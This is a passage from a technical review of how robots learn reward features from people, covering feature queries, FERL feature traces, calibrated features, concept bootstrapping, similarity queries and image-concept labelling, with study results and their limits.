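This score is high when the robot can't predict the answer, even if that is because the person will be guessing. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) proved that for plain comparisons, showing identical paths achieves the highest possible score, although the answer reveals nothing. The paper proposes choosing questions by *information gain* instead, the expected reduction in the robot's uncertainty about θ. This favours questions whose answers the robot can't predict but the person can give with confidence.

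The two scores rank questions differently in the coffee example, with both the choice and the reason counted:

| Pair of paths | Expected volume removed | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| A ahead on both features | 0.57 | 0.31 |
| A ahead on distance, behind on levelness | 0.71 | 0.51 |
| Identical paths | 0.75 | 0 |

Basu and colleagues reduced this risk by choosing from about 7,000 prepared pairs of paths, where each path was the best for some plausible reward. Bıyık and colleagues also use information gain to decide when to stop. They subtract a penalty for each question, such as the time it takes to answer, from its information gain, and the robot stops asking when no question's gain exceeds its penalty.

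### Simulated drivers and the "I don't know" answer

Basu and colleagues tested rich queries on driving style, using seven features such as speed and distance to other cars. They simulated people with 20 sets of true weights, who answered up to 40 queries. When the answers had no errors, rich queries gave the true weights a higher probability than comparisons alone and led to better driving.

They also did better with realistic errors, but the feature answers may not be the only reason. In a pilot study, people chose between paths more reliably when they also had to give a reason (an estimated β_c of 5.65, compared with 1.6), and the simulation included this difference. The researchers suggest that the choices were easier because rich queries tend to show paths that differ in only a few features.

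The researchers also let the simulated people answer "I don't know" to the feature question when all the features were about equally responsible. After that answer, the robot learned only from the choice. For one set of true weights, this option raised the probability of those weights after 40 queries from 0.012 to 0.016.

Next, the robot anticipated these answers when selecting questions, so that it could avoid questions people would skip. It calculated the expected volume removed as a weighted average of the volumes removed with and without a feature answer. The probability of the true weights fell to 0.003, about as low as with no feature questions, even though this change should have helped.

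Basu and colleagues suspect that the volume score interacts badly with the model of skipping. The proof by Bıyık and colleagues suggests how this could happen. When people are only just willing to answer a question rather than skip it, their answer is nearly unpredictable, so the question scores highly even though they are close to guessing. Neither group tested this explanation, and the result comes from a single set of weights. Until someone tests the explanation, it is safer to let people skip questions but leave the model of skipping out of the volume score.

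### Real drivers, and the effort of giving reasons

Ten students with driving experience then answered 20 queries of each type. In 10 new traffic situations, each student watched one drive that followed the reward learned from comparisons and one that followed the reward learned from rich queries. They preferred the drive based on rich queries 74% of the time. They also agreed strongly that the feature questions had helped them compare the paths (6.3 on a seven-point scale). However, 20 rich queries can produce up to 40 answers, so the study shows an advantage per query, but not per answer or per minute.

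In *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024) ask people to compare individual features as well as whole examples, and to describe in words which features mattered. Their method treats every feature a person leaves out as irrelevant to that choice. If the woman prefers a slow path 60 centimetres from her face to a fast one at 20 centimetres, and mentions only the distance, the robot adds an invented example in which the two speeds are swapped and her preference stays the same.

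This can go wrong if she also cares about speed but found the distance more important. Peng and colleagues limit the error by swapping only the values that appeared in the pair, instead of assuming that speed never matters. Swapping has no effect on a feature with the same value on both paths, so the robot learns nothing false if she doesn't mention tilt because both mugs were level.

In one study, 36 people in three groups judged mushrooms according to preferences the researchers had given them. People who compared every feature took longer and were more frustrated than people who only compared whole mushrooms. Those who also described the important features showed no significant increase in time or frustration, and their answers produced the most accurate rewards. With only 12 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a moderate increase in effort.

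### The limit of a fixed list

In Basu and colleagues' method, the person picks from the features the robot already uses, which must be ones that people understand. The answer can raise a feature's weight or effectively discard the feature by lowering its weight towards zero, but it cannot add a new feature. In Cakmak and Thomaz's first experiment, however, people could think up a new feature while handling the blocks. Perceptual concept bootstrapping, a method for teaching new concepts from labels, uses three yes-or-no feature questions only to narrow down the inputs before the labelling starts.

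A fixed list of features can also teach the robot something false, much as a push away from the woman's body did when the robot had a feature for height but none for distance from people. If she prefers a path because it stays away from her face but can only choose between height and levelness, she may name height because that path is also lower. Answering "I don't know" would prevent this error, but the robot could not tell whether she was undecided or had a reason that was missing from the list.

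A "none of these" option, which Basu and colleagues did not offer, would let the robot make that distinction. Suppose the robot starts with a 10% probability that a feature is missing, and the woman says "none of these" 70% of the time when one is missing and 5% of the time otherwise. One such answer raises the probability to 0.07/(0.07 + 0.045) ≈ 0.61, and a second, if independent, raises it to 0.96. These answers would complement the confidence estimates based on pushes and demonstrations, which can't distinguish a missing feature from a clumsy movement. But people can also reject a list because they don't recognise the robot's name for their concept, as happened with "ct", so the robot should first show what each feature means. Even when "none of these" is correct, the person still has to convey what the missing feature is.

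### Questions written by language models

Language models can now write questions and interpret answers in ordinary language. *BED-LLM* (2025) describes a system that chooses its questions by information gain. In a test on 200 invented profiles of film taste, with a language model playing each user, the system recommended better films than a model simply prompted to ask questions, especially when the questioner and the simulated user were different kinds of model. *When to Ask a Question* (2026) analyses how many features a model should ask about before guessing the rest from the known distribution of people's preferences. Such guesses will tend to be wrong about preferences particular to one household, so those preferences are the most worth asking about.

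People answering in their own words can give a reason that nobody put on a list. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a person who always prefers a large red box to a small blue one. The choices alone don't reveal whether size or colour matters, but the reason "because it picks up the large box" shows that size does. The paper's method converts the reason into a direction in the network's internal representation, then trains the network so that differences along that direction mainly account for the choice. Training can therefore shape a feature to fit the reason, provided that the network's inputs contain the necessary information.

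*GUIDE*, a system for financial advice, comes closest to a working "none of these". Tiwari, Jabarian and colleagues (2026), in *GUIDE*, combine a language model with a list of preference dimensions, such as risk tolerance. The system can ask which of two dimensions matters more, which is a feature query, or which of two portfolios the person prefers. If a free-text answer mentions something that matches no dimension, the language model can propose a new one. The proposal has to pass three checks:

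- It must correspond to measured properties of the portfolios.
- It must cover something that the existing dimensions do not.
- The properties it combines must not pull strongly against each other.

The researchers tested *GUIDE* on five types of investor, all played by a language model. They measured the share of the initial shortfall from the best portfolio that each version removed per turn, up to its best result. In versions that asked only about pairs of portfolios, letting the system discover new dimensions raised this share from 1.4% to 24.4% for an investor who cared about sustainability, but only from 6.3% to 7.5% for a cautious retiree. Adding the other types of question improved the result for four investors, sometimes only slightly, and worsened it for the fifth. No human investors took part, so it is unclear how well the system would recognise a new dimension in what real people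 say.

Each new dimension in *GUIDE* is a weighted average of properties that the system already measures. This can be enough for "sustainable" if the data include sustainability scores. But it could not give a robot the distance between a mug and a face if the robot measures only their coordinates, because distance is not a weighted average of coordinates.

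## Teaching a feature by guiding a robot from more of it to less

A woman who cannot write a formula for personal space can still show what she means by moving the robot's arm. She places the gripper where it bothers her most, in front of her face, and guides it away until it no longer bothers her. The states the arm passes through form a feature trace. Bobu and colleagues introduced feature traces at a 2021 conference as part of Feature Expansive Reward Learning (FERL), a method they extended in a 2022 journal article. FERL trains a small neural network to compute the new feature from coordinates, so the feature can be a distance or a more complicated function of what the robot measures.

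Bobu and colleagues rejected the alternative of having people rate arm positions with numbers, because the robot would need very many ratings and people are unreliable at putting precise numbers on their preferences. In a trace, the woman only has to keep the intrusion falling as she moves the arm. If the trace consists of the states s₀, s₁, …, sₙ, Bobu and colleagues assume that φ(sᵢ) ≥ φ(sⱼ) whenever i < j.

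Traces also cover states that demonstrations leave out. A trace starts with the mug right up at the woman's face. A good handover never brings it there, so a demonstration contains no data about how bad that would be.

### The personal-space feature

Bobu and colleagues tested the method on features whose formulas they knew, so that they could measure the error. Their formula for personal space is

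φ(s) = max{0.3 − √((d_front/3)² + d_side²), 0}

Here d_front and d_side are the gripper's horizontal distances from the person in metres, d_front along the direction she faces and d_side at right angles to it. Dividing d_front by 3 makes the zone extend three times as far in front of her as to her side, so the value reaches zero at 90 centimetres in front and 30 centimetres to the side. At 30 centimetres in front, the value is 0.2, two-thirds of the maximum.

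This formula is cruder than most people's idea of personal space. It leaves out height, so a gripper far above her head counts as intruding, and the zone is as deep behind her as in front.

To teach the feature, the person repeatedly starts the arm right in front of the body and guides it outwards in different directions, stopping at the edge of an imagined ellipse. Forward traces are therefore long and sideways traces are short. The traces need to differ because ten copies of one trace teach the robot no more than one copy.

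### From traces to a trained feature

The network's output should fall along every trace. For two states s and s′, FERL models the probability that s has the higher value as

P(s ≻ s′) = exp(φ(s)) / [exp(φ(s)) + exp(φ(s′))]

This is the exponential model of choice again, applied to one feature instead of the whole reward. The *ordering loss* adds up the errors over all pairs in which s comes before s′ on the same trace:

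L_ord = − Σ log P(s ≻ s′)

A pair of states adds 0.69 to the loss if the network gives both the same value, 0.31 if it gives the earlier state a value 1 higher, and 1.31 if it gives the earlier state a value 1 lower. A pair in the wrong order only raises the loss, so a few unsteady movements by the teacher do little harm.

Ordering alone can't teach this version of personal space. Every trace leads away from the person, so plain distance from her also puts every pair in the right order. The extra information lies in the lengths of the traces, because the long forward traces and the short sideways ones should all end at the same low value. FERL uses this information through an *equivalence loss*, which covers all pairs of starting states and all pairs of end states:

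L_equiv = − Σ [log P(s ≻ s′) + log P(s′ ≻ s)]

Each pair adds at least 1.39 to the loss. It adds exactly that when its two values are equal, and 1.63 when they differ by 1. With plain distance, a point 90 centimetres in front and a point 30 centimetres to the side have different values, so the loss can fall further if the network learns to give them the same value.

The total loss is L_ord + λL_equiv, where λ sets the balance between the two parts.

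A person can produce many training pairs by moving the arm a few times. In the 2022 article, a trace has 31 states on average. Every two states on a trace form an ordered pair, so a trace of that length gives 31 × 30 / 2 = 465 pairs, and ten such traces give 4,650. Pairing the ten starts with each other adds 45 pairs, and pairing the ten ends adds another 45, for 4,740 in all. These pairs overlap heavily and carry much less information than 4,740 separate judgements would.

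With so few equivalence pairs, training could produce a feature that decreases along each trace but starts and ends at different values on different traces. Bobu and colleagues therefore repeated each equivalence pair five times and set λ to 10. In the example, this gives the 90 equivalence pairs a total weight of 4,500, close to the ordered pairs' total.

Some traces can't run from the feature's highest value to its lowest. Suppose a table keeps the arm from getting closer than 60 centimetres in front of the woman. The intrusion there is 0.1, a third of the maximum, so she can tell the robot that the trace starts at 33%. Before comparing this start with the other starts, FERL adds the missing 67% of the feature's range to the start's value. The loss is then lowest when the network puts the start a third of the way up the range. She can also give these optional *relative values* for the ends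 of traces. Using them requires some of the numerical rating that traces were meant to avoid, but only for one or two states per trace.

### Adding the feature to the reward

When a push with a low confidence β has led the robot to ask for traces and train a new feature, it returns to that push to set the feature's weight, which starts at zero. It works out how the push would have bent its planned path τ into a new path τ_H. If Φ(τ) stands for the feature totals along a path and α for the size of the learning step, the update is

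θ ← θ + α(Φ(τ_H) − Φ(τ))

(Both papers print a minus sign before α, which suits weights that express costs. The plus sign fits a reward in which higher scores are better.)

Suppose the planned path has a total intrusion of 3 and the bent path a total of 1. With α = 0.5, the weight on intrusion goes from 0 to 0.5 × (1 − 3) = −1, and the robot plans a new path that stays out of the woman's personal space. The push also brought the arm slightly closer to the table, but the robot doesn't change the weight on height. It updates only the feature that changed the most, because earlier research found that people find it easier to correct one feature at a time. Changes are only comparable if features have similar scales, so FERL normalises the network's output after training.

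A single push is enough to set the weight, though the weight's size depends on α and on how far the woman pushed. Later corrections can adjust the weight.

FERL also has an offline version for a robot that starts with no features. The person teaches every feature with traces and then gives a few demonstrations. The robot learns the feature weights from the demonstrations by ordinary inverse reinforcement learning.

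### How accurate the features were

The researchers taught six features to a seven-joint arm:

- height above the table
- the tilt of a cup
- horizontal distance from a laptop
- distance from a laptop that stands somewhere new during the test
- personal space
- a feature that is high above either of two objects and somewhat lower in the space between them

They recorded 20 traces for each feature, or 40 for the moved laptop and the pair of objects, and trained networks on random subsets of different sizes. They compared each network's output with the true formula at 10,000 states drawn from everywhere the arm could reach. Many of these states were far from any trace, so a network that had only memorised the traces would have done badly.

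With more traces, the error fell significantly and the results depended less on which traces the researchers had drawn. Four traces were enough for height and distance from the laptop. With ten traces, the learned versions of most features, including personal space, closely resembled the formulas. For the pair of objects, the network learned only the general shape.

These traces came from experts who knew how the algorithm worked. To test whether other people could teach the same features, the researchers recruited 12 participants aged 18 to 30, all with a technical background. The pandemic prevented work with the real arm, so participants dragged a simulated one with a mouse. They practised on a simpler feature, distance from a person, and saw a picture of what the robot had learned. Then they taught height above the table, distance from the laptop and personal space, giving ten traces for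 each and receiving no feedback.

The participants' features had far lower errors than untrained networks. They did not differ significantly from features taught by experts in the same simulator (p = 0.096), but a study of this size could easily miss a real difference. Bobu and colleagues expect novices to do somewhat worse than experts. Several participants complained that they knew which traces they wanted to give but struggled to make them with a mouse.

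Teachers may be able to judge their own success. In the survey, participants who beat the average on all three features were more confident that the robot had learned correctly, even before they saw the result. With 12 people, this is only weak evidence.

A larger gap in the study is that the researchers chose the features, explained them and showed them as three-dimensional pictures, so it tested only whether people can convey a concept that someone has just defined for them. Outside the study, a woman who pushes a robot arm away from her face has to work out for herself what bothered her.

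### Comparison with learning from demonstrations alone

The main alternative to FERL is *deep inverse reinforcement learning*, in which a neural network learns the whole reward from demonstrations, without learning separate features first. Bobu and colleagues compared the two methods on a robot that lacked one feature: distance from the laptop, height above the table or personal space. The robot already had two other features, one of which was irrelevant to the task, and both methods could use them. The demonstrations averaged 61 states and the traces 31.

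FERL learned a reward closer to the true one than deep inverse reinforcement learning did at every amount of data, from one trace or demonstration to ten. Its error fell steadily with more traces, while the other method's error had no such trend. FERL also produced better paths between 100 random pairs of starting points and goals. Its reward was still more accurate when it used features that the 12 participants had taught in the simulator, even though deep inverse reinforcement learning had expert demonstrations on the real arm. Experts still supplied the pushes that set FERL's weights, so no novice completed the whole process.

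The results were more mixed when the robot had to learn everything from scratch. For rewards that depended on one, two or three features, FERL received up to ten traces and one demonstration per feature, while deep inverse reinforcement learning received up to 10, 20 or 30 demonstrations respectively. Deep inverse reinforcement learning eventually did just as well when only height above the table mattered. With expert traces, FERL learned more accurate rewards and produced better paths when two or three features mattered.

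With the participants' traces, however, FERL had no significant advantage in learning from scratch. Bobu and colleagues suspect that the awkward simulator was to blame, and they point out that the competing method had only expert data from the real arm. Both explanations are plausible but untested. A simpler one is that when a robot lacks one feature, its accurate existing features limit the harm from a noisy new one, but when it learns three features from novices, the errors add up, and the few demonstrations used to set the weights can't correct the features.

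The comparison also favors FERL because the true reward was always a weighted sum of the features the teacher had taught, which is the form FERL assumes. If a teacher overlooked a feature or taught the wrong one, FERL would build that mistake into the reward, while a network that learns from the full state could in principle still learn the right reward with enough demonstrations.

The evidence is therefore strongest for teaching a robot one missing feature when the rest of its feature list is sound, as with the coffee robot.

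### Where traces are hard to give

To give a trace, a person has to know a path along which the feature steadily falls. Such a path is easy to find for distance from a face. It is harder to think of an informative one for "slow down near objects", and a person may not know how to begin with something as abstract as comfort. Rules with a sharp boundary, such as never crossing a line, are also awkward to show by gradual movement.

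Fragility is even harder to teach this way, because a wine glass stays equally fragile wherever the arm goes. The teacher would have to change the object instead. Ngui and colleagues make this possible in extended reality, where people work with a virtual robot and can, for example, swap an empty cup for a full one. A virtual arm also solves a practical problem with teaching personal space, because every trace begins with the arm where the person least wants it.

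Their method also adds "no preference" traces, along which the feature should stay constant. In their experiment with open and closed cups, the researchers moved the arm away from the laptop while it held an open cup, and gave an equal number of "no preference" traces with a closed one. Two of their models, which represent the scene as a network of objects with attributes, then had almost no error for the closed cup. A similar approach might work for fragility, with ordinary traces for the wine glass and "no preference" traces for a steel bowl, as long as the robot's inputs distinguish the two.

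Bobu and colleagues originally wanted to give the network 36 numbers as input: 27 coordinates of the robot's joints and the objects, and 9 numbers for the gripper's orientation. But many of these numbers change together as the arm moves, and with so few traces the network often relied on the wrong ones. This made the features for personal space and the moved laptop significantly worse, so in the main experiments they trained each feature on either positions alone or orientation alone.

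To choose the inputs automatically, the researchers trained one network on each set of inputs with half of the traces and kept the set that better predicted the other half. This rule chose correctly about 85% of the time, but a wrong choice made the feature worse than it would have been without the rule. They also suggest asking the person, which would be a feature query such as "Does it matter where the gripper is, or which way it points?" Separating the inputs also excludes concepts that depend on both. A knife near someone's face is worse when it points at them, and a network that receives only positions cannot learn this.

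Bobu and colleagues propose two untested improvements. The robot could train several networks on the same traces and request new traces from states where the networks' outputs differ, so the person wouldn't have to think of informative starting points. It could also show people the learned feature, or the behaviour it leads to, and let them reject the feature before adding it to the reward.

### When a feature's importance depends on context

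The formula for personal space gives everyone the same ellipse on every occasion. According to *SensHRPS* (2025), the distance people prefer from a robot varies considerably with the robot's size, direction of movement and social role, and people often want more room around tall or humanlike robots. What the robot carries should matter too. The woman may accept a spoon at 20 centimetres but find a carving knife too close at 40.

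A reward with a single weight on distance can't express this. If more distance is better, the knife at 40 centimetres always scores higher than the spoon at 20. The robot could learn a separate reward for each utensil, but then it would have to relearn how distance trades off against everything else. Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu (2025), in *Context Matters*, propose to leave the weights alone and adjust the feature. A *calibrated feature* φ′ᵢ takes the original feature's value together with the full state and returns a new value between 0 and 1:

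R(s) = θ·φ′(s), where φ′ᵢ(s) = fᵢ(φᵢ(s), s)

The function fᵢ is a small neural network. For distance from the woman, it might return 0.9 for the spoon at 20 centimetres and 0.5 for the knife at 40. The weight θᵢ still represents how much she cares about her personal space compared with, say, a quick handover.

The robot learns fᵢ from *contextual feature queries*. It shows the person two states and asks in which one it better respects a particular feature, given the context. The person picks one or answers that they are equal. Training uses the same kind of loss as FERL, with "equal" answers replacing the matched starts and ends. These answers are important because they show when a feature stops mattering. If the stove is off, the gripper respects "distance from the stove" equally well everywhere.

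In simulation, a robot arm carried a block, a cup or a utensil, and three features mattered in each case. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues compared calibrated features with networks that had to learn the effects of context from general questions about which state a person prefers. Both approaches received 100 training questions when context affected one feature and 300 when it affected all three. The researchers then used each approach to learn ten new rewards from a few more preference questions, and measured the percentage of pairs of states that the learned rewards ranked correctly.

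When only distance from the person depended on context, calibrated features ranked 82.7% of pairs correctly after five questions, compared with 69.1% for the best alternative. The largest gain in any test was 14.9 percentage points. When context affected all three features, the gains after five questions fell to between 3.9 and 9.3 points. Part of the larger gain came from the researchers specifying which feature depended on context, which let the method use all 100 questions on that feature.

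*Context Matters* also reports that calibrated features need a tenth as many preference questions as the alternatives to reach the same accuracy on a new task. This figure does not include the initial 100 or 300 questions, which the person answers once to teach the features. The method is therefore most useful for a robot that does many tasks for the same person.

In a study with 12 people aged 22 to 65, each participant taught the robot how the sharpness of a utensil should affect its distance from a person, and how the heat of a stove should affect its distance from the stove. They answered 100 questions about each feature, which the researchers expected to take eight to ten minutes. Participants then inspected four unlabelled versions of the feature and rated how well each one matched their wishes, on a scale from 4 to 28. The average ratings were:

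| Questions used for training | Distance from the person | Distance from the stove |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (original feature) | 10.9 | 13.7 |
| 25 | 20.5 | 18.3 |
| 50 | 22.0 | 22.6 |
| 100 | 22.8 | 22.6 |

Participants rated every calibrated version significantly higher than the original feature. Across both features combined, they rated versions calibrated with 50 questions significantly higher than those calibrated with 25, but ratings levelled off after 50. The original was easy to beat because it ignored what participants had just spent several minutes teaching. Participants also judged coloured maps of the feature's values and never saw a robot act on them. The levelling off is more useful to a teacher because it suggests that about five minutes of questions per feature may be enough.

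A robot can't simply come with a standard rule, because the participants wanted different things. Six of the 12 gave much the same general rule for personal space, that sharper utensils should stay further away. The other six described five different variants. One wanted a zone that no utensil could enter, which would be larger for sharper utensils, while another did not mind where the spoon and the spatula went. For the stove, five people had their own rules, including one who made an exception for spatulas.

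Calibration adjusts an existing feature, so a robot with no feature for distance from people would first have to learn one, for instance from traces. The state must also include the context, as it included the utensil's sharpness in the simulations.

The method also had trouble learning when a feature should stop mattering. In the simulations, the calibrated distance from the stove still varied with the robot's position when the stove was off. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues attribute this to choosing states at random, which can miss important regions. A stove temperature drawn at random from a continuous range is almost never exactly zero, so the robot hardly ever asked about a stove that was off. The problem did not appear in the user study, where the stove had only a few possible settings.

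They suggest collecting dense data within single important contexts, and feature traces are a possible model for this. The woman could trace her personal space once with a spoon in the gripper and once with a knife, then answer a few questions comparing the two. The traces would show how intrusion falls with distance for each utensil, and her answers would put both traces on the same scale.

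## Teaching with labelled examples and similarity judgements

Feature traces suit properties that change as the arm moves, but many concepts describe the objects themselves. People can teach "upright" or "fragile" more easily by looking at a case and saying yes or no. Each label takes a second or two, and people can label a property they could not define. However, a network needs thousands of labelled examples to learn a concept directly from *point clouds*, the sets of points on objects' visible surfaces that a robot receives from its depth camera.

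### Teaching a simple version that labels the rest

Bobu, Paxton and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Perceptual Concepts by Bootstrapping from Human Queries*, reduce the number by having the robot learn each concept twice. In a simulator, the computer knows the exact position, orientation and size of every object. These few numbers are *privileged information*, which is available during training but not when the robot is at work. Sharmanska, Quadrianto and Lampert (2014), in *Learning to Transfer Privileged Information*, trace the general idea to a 2009 framework by Vapnik and Vashist, and use such information to tell a learner which training images are easy and which are hard. Bobu and colleagues use it to produce labels:

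1. The simulator shows the person scenes with two objects. She labels each scene 1 if the concept applies and 0 if it does not.
2. A small network learns the concept from the objects' positions, orientations and sizes.
3. The simulator generates 80,000 random scenes, and the small network labels them all.
4. A larger network learns the concept from simulated point clouds of those scenes. The robot uses only this network.

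The method assumes that a scene has the same correct label whether the input is a list of poses or a point cloud. This assumption fails if another object hides the part that matters, such as the opening of a mug. It also fails if either input lacks the information needed to identify the concept. For example, positions and sizes do not distinguish a wine glass from a steel goblet of the same shape. If the simulator stored how easily each object breaks, the small network could learn fragility. But a point cloud records only shape, so the larger network could at best learn to use shape as a proxy for fragility.

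### Results on nine spatial concepts

The researchers taught nine concepts: near, upright, two versions of "above", two kinds of alignment, and three concepts for where one object lies relative to another's front or top. Six depend on how the objects are built, for example on which side of a teapot is its front. A formula for each concept supplied the labels, so all the teachers were simulated.

The first test used 20,000 new scenes, half of them positive, so guessing would score 50%. After 500 labels, the bootstrapped networks classified at least 80% of the scenes correctly for most concepts. Networks that learned directly from randomly chosen, labelled point clouds eventually reached about 70% on "near" and the two versions of "above", but did no better than guessing on the other six.

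In the other test, the computer started from 1,000 scenes where the concept did not apply and searched for a new pose of one object that would maximise the learned concept. The result was then checked against the formula. The bootstrapped concepts produced a correct pose more than 50% of the time, while several of the directly learned ones barely exceeded 10%. Each figure comes from a single random seed.

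This optimisation test is closer to how a robot uses a feature, because the planner searches for high-scoring states, including any that the network scores highly by mistake. A robot using a concept that classifies 80% of random scenes correctly may therefore still put the mug in the wrong place almost half the time.

The researchers also tested the concepts on a real robot arm with a depth camera. They report good poses for objects the networks had never seen, but give no success rate. Hidden surfaces could cause failures, and the moved object sometimes hit the stationary one because the search ignored collisions.

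Before the labelling, the robot can ask three feature questions:

- Does the concept concern a single object?
- Does it depend on the objects' absolute poses or on their relative pose?
- Does the size of the objects matter?

Each answer removes inputs that the small network would otherwise have to learn to ignore. For "upright", the first answer removes everything about the second object. Answering the questions takes the teacher a few seconds, and it sped up learning considerably for all nine concepts.

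To imitate careless teachers, Bobu and colleagues flipped some of the labels at random. The small network still worked with error rates of 1 to 10%, but performed far worse at 25%. As the researchers acknowledge, people's mistakes are seldom random. If a teacher consistently accepts bottles that lean away from her because the tilt is hard to see, the small network will learn her mistake and repeat it across the 80,000 scenes.

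### What ten minutes of teaching buys

When two objects are placed at random, one is rarely above the other. For concepts other than "near" and "forward", random scenes contained on average only 0.08 positive cases for every negative one, and a network can't learn a boundary from negatives alone. The person can instead arrange the objects in the simulator and label the result, which the paper calls a demonstration query. She can then give equal numbers of positives and negatives, but each case takes longer. An expert needed 2 minutes to label 100 scenes and 10 minutes to arrange 100.

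In ten minutes, a person can label 500 random scenes or arrange 100. About 7.4% of the random scenes (0.08/1.08) are positive, which gives 37 positives and 463 negatives. The arranged scenes give 50 of each, so arranging scenes produces more positives in the same time.

Labels become more competitive when the robot chooses the scenes, which is known as *active learning*. After each batch of 100 labels, the small network trains again and the robot picks new scenes in one of three ways:

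- **Random:** it generates a scene at random, to explore.
- **Confusion:** it searches for a scene that the network scores close to 0.5, where it is least sure of the answer.
- **Augmentation:** it copies a scene with the rarer label and changes it slightly.

Suppose the first 100 scenes are random and yield 7 positives. Of the next 400, half are altered copies of positives and half are random. If half of the copies are still positive, they add 100, and the random scenes add another 15:

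| Ten minutes of | Cases | Positives | Negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random labels | 500 | 37 | 463 |
| Arranged scenes | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Labels with augmentation (assumed rates) | 500 | 122 | 378 |

Altered copies resemble one another, so 122 of them provide less information than 122 independent positives. But only 10% of the labels need to be positive to match the 50 positives from arranged scenes.

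The experiments support this estimate. Active selection helped most for concepts with few positive examples and made little difference for "near" and "forward". Augmentation helped most when there were few labels, and a random mixture of exploration and confusion was the most reliable way to choose the remaining scenes. With the feature questions included, the final networks reached 80% on most concepts after 500 actively chosen labels or 200 arranged scenes. At the expert's speed, the labels would take 10 minutes and the scenes 20.

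These times depend on the simulator, which can show a new scene instantly. In Cakmak and Thomaz's study, a physical robot needed 17.4 seconds to act out a label query and get an answer. At that rate, 500 labels would take about two hours and 25 minutes.

Active learning can also be unpleasant for the teacher. *Power to the People* (Amershi, Cakmak and colleagues, 2014) describes an earlier experiment in which a robot chose all the examples. The robot learned faster, but people found the constant questions annoying, and some lost track of what they were teaching. The confusion strategy, like choosing questions by expected volume removed, may favour cases where people are close to guessing. This could cause extra wrong labels, which the noise experiment did not test.

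### Asking which behaviours are alike

A teacher can only label examples of a concept they have already singled out. A woman who dislikes how a robot hands over her coffee may not know whether closeness, height or tilt bothers her. In *SIRL*, Bobu, Liu and colleagues (2023) instead show people three robot movements and ask which two are most alike. The idea is that two movements will seem alike if they match on everything that matters to the person, even if they look different.

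A network φ turns each movement into a short list of numbers. Let d(A, B) be the squared distance between the lists for movements A and B. If the person picks A and B as the similar pair and leaves out C, the loss for that answer is

max{d(A, B) − d(A, C) + α, 0} + max{d(A, B) − d(B, C) + α, 0}

The loss is zero once A and B are closer to each other than either is to C by at least α. Suppose A and B keep the mug away from the woman's face, one high above the table and one low, while C passes close to her face. With α = 1, d(A, B) = 2, d(A, C) = 4 and d(B, C) = 2.5, the first term is 0 and the second is 0.5, so training will move B closer to A or further from C.

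Her answer suggests that closeness matters and that height matters less, although she named neither. A "too close" label would have given no information about height. Similarity answers can therefore teach several features at once, and they teach the network which differences to ignore. They don't show whether closeness is good or bad, so the robot still has to learn the reward, for instance from preference queries. They also don't produce a separate, named feature, since information about closeness may be spread over all the numbers in the list.

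The researchers simulated a robot arm whose movements had four relevant features: height above the table, the tilt of the cup, distance from a laptop, and personal space. Each movement consisted of 2,037 numbers. The output of a network trained on 1,000 similarity answers predicted the four features better than the output of networks trained on 1,000 preference answers. The rewards the robot then learned also ranked new movements more accurately. But with only 100 answers, the similarity network was no better than an untrained one.

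An untrained network often did better than one trained on preferences. Preferences depend on a particular task, so a network can learn features that merely correlate with what people preferred in that task, and those features hamper it later. Similarity judgements are meant to avoid this, because the people giving them aren't asked what is good for any one task.

In one study, ten people, most with a technical background, each answered 100 similarity questions about a simulated arm. The researchers trained one network on the pooled answers. Its output predicted the true features twice as well as an untrained network's. It also led to significantly more accurate rewards (p = 0.025), including for people whose own similarity answers the researchers had left out. A group can therefore provide the similarity answers, and each new user then provides only preferences.

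The improvement was much smaller than in simulation, and the study covered only height and distance from the laptop. The researchers had removed the person from the scene, so personal space remains untested with real teachers. Some participants changed their judgement when they changed the camera angle. Others struggled when two movements matched in height and another two matched in distance from the laptop. To answer, they had to decide which feature mattered more, so their answers probably reflected their preferences to some extent.

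### Subjective concepts in images

Simulators help little with concepts such as "fragile", which depend on how real objects look. Large pretrained image models are another way to reduce the number of labels needed. They convert an image into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that already captures much of its content, so a small network can learn a new concept from a few hundred embeddings.

*Agile Modeling* (Stretcu, Vendrow and colleagues, 2023) presents a system built on this principle for concepts that people define differently, such as "gourmet tuna". The user describes the concept in a few phrases and can add phrases for what it is not, such as "canned tuna". The system retrieves matching images from a large collection, and the user marks 100 of them as positive or negative. A small network learns from the embeddings of these labelled images, and the system then searches 10 million images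 for those the network is least sure about. The user labels another 100, and the cycle repeats five times.

Fourteen volunteers each taught one concept. They took 2 minutes and 49 seconds on average to label 100 images, and about 24 minutes for the whole process with 600 labels. The baseline was a pretrained model given only the concept's name. After five minutes of the user's time, the taught classifier scored at least 3% higher than this baseline on the area under the precision-recall curve, a measure of accuracy that is 1 for a perfect classifier. After 24 minutes the gain was 16%, most of it from the first three rounds of active learning.

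The 24 minutes do not include testing. Each volunteer also labelled an evaluation set of more than 500 images, which takes another 14 minutes at their median speed of 1.7 seconds per image. Teaching the concept and testing the result therefore take about 38 minutes in total.

Stretcu and colleagues also tested whether paid crowd workers could do the labelling by following instructions from the concept's owner. They split the concepts into seven easy and seven hard ones, based on how well the baseline had done. On the hard concepts, 600 labels from the owner produced a better classifier than 3,000 labels from the crowd. A household's idea of what is fragile is likely to be a hard concept in this sense, so the people who live there should do the labelling.

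Toubal, Avinash and colleagues (2024), in *Modeling Collaborator*, replaced most of the owner's labels with a machine's. A language model breaks the concept down into simple questions, such as "is the food tuna", and a vision-language model answers them for each image. The language model then decides whether the concept applies. The owner labels only 100 images, which the system uses to choose among six ways of running this procedure. The automatic labels then train a small network like the one in Agile Modeling. The table gives the average area under the precision-recall curve for each source of labels:

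| Source of labels | Images per concept | Easy concepts | Hard concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept's owner | about 600 | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| Crowd | about 600 | 0.72 | 0.57 |
| Crowd | about 3,000 | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| Modeling Collaborator | about 3,000 | 0.73 | 0.60 |

On the hard concepts, the automatic labels did as well as the owner's on average, but not on every concept. For "healthy dish", the owner's labels scored 0.59 and the automatic ones 0.53. The owner's work also fell by a factor of six, not twenty, because Toubal and colleagues write that Agile Modeling required about 2,000 labels, while the original paper and their own table both report 600.

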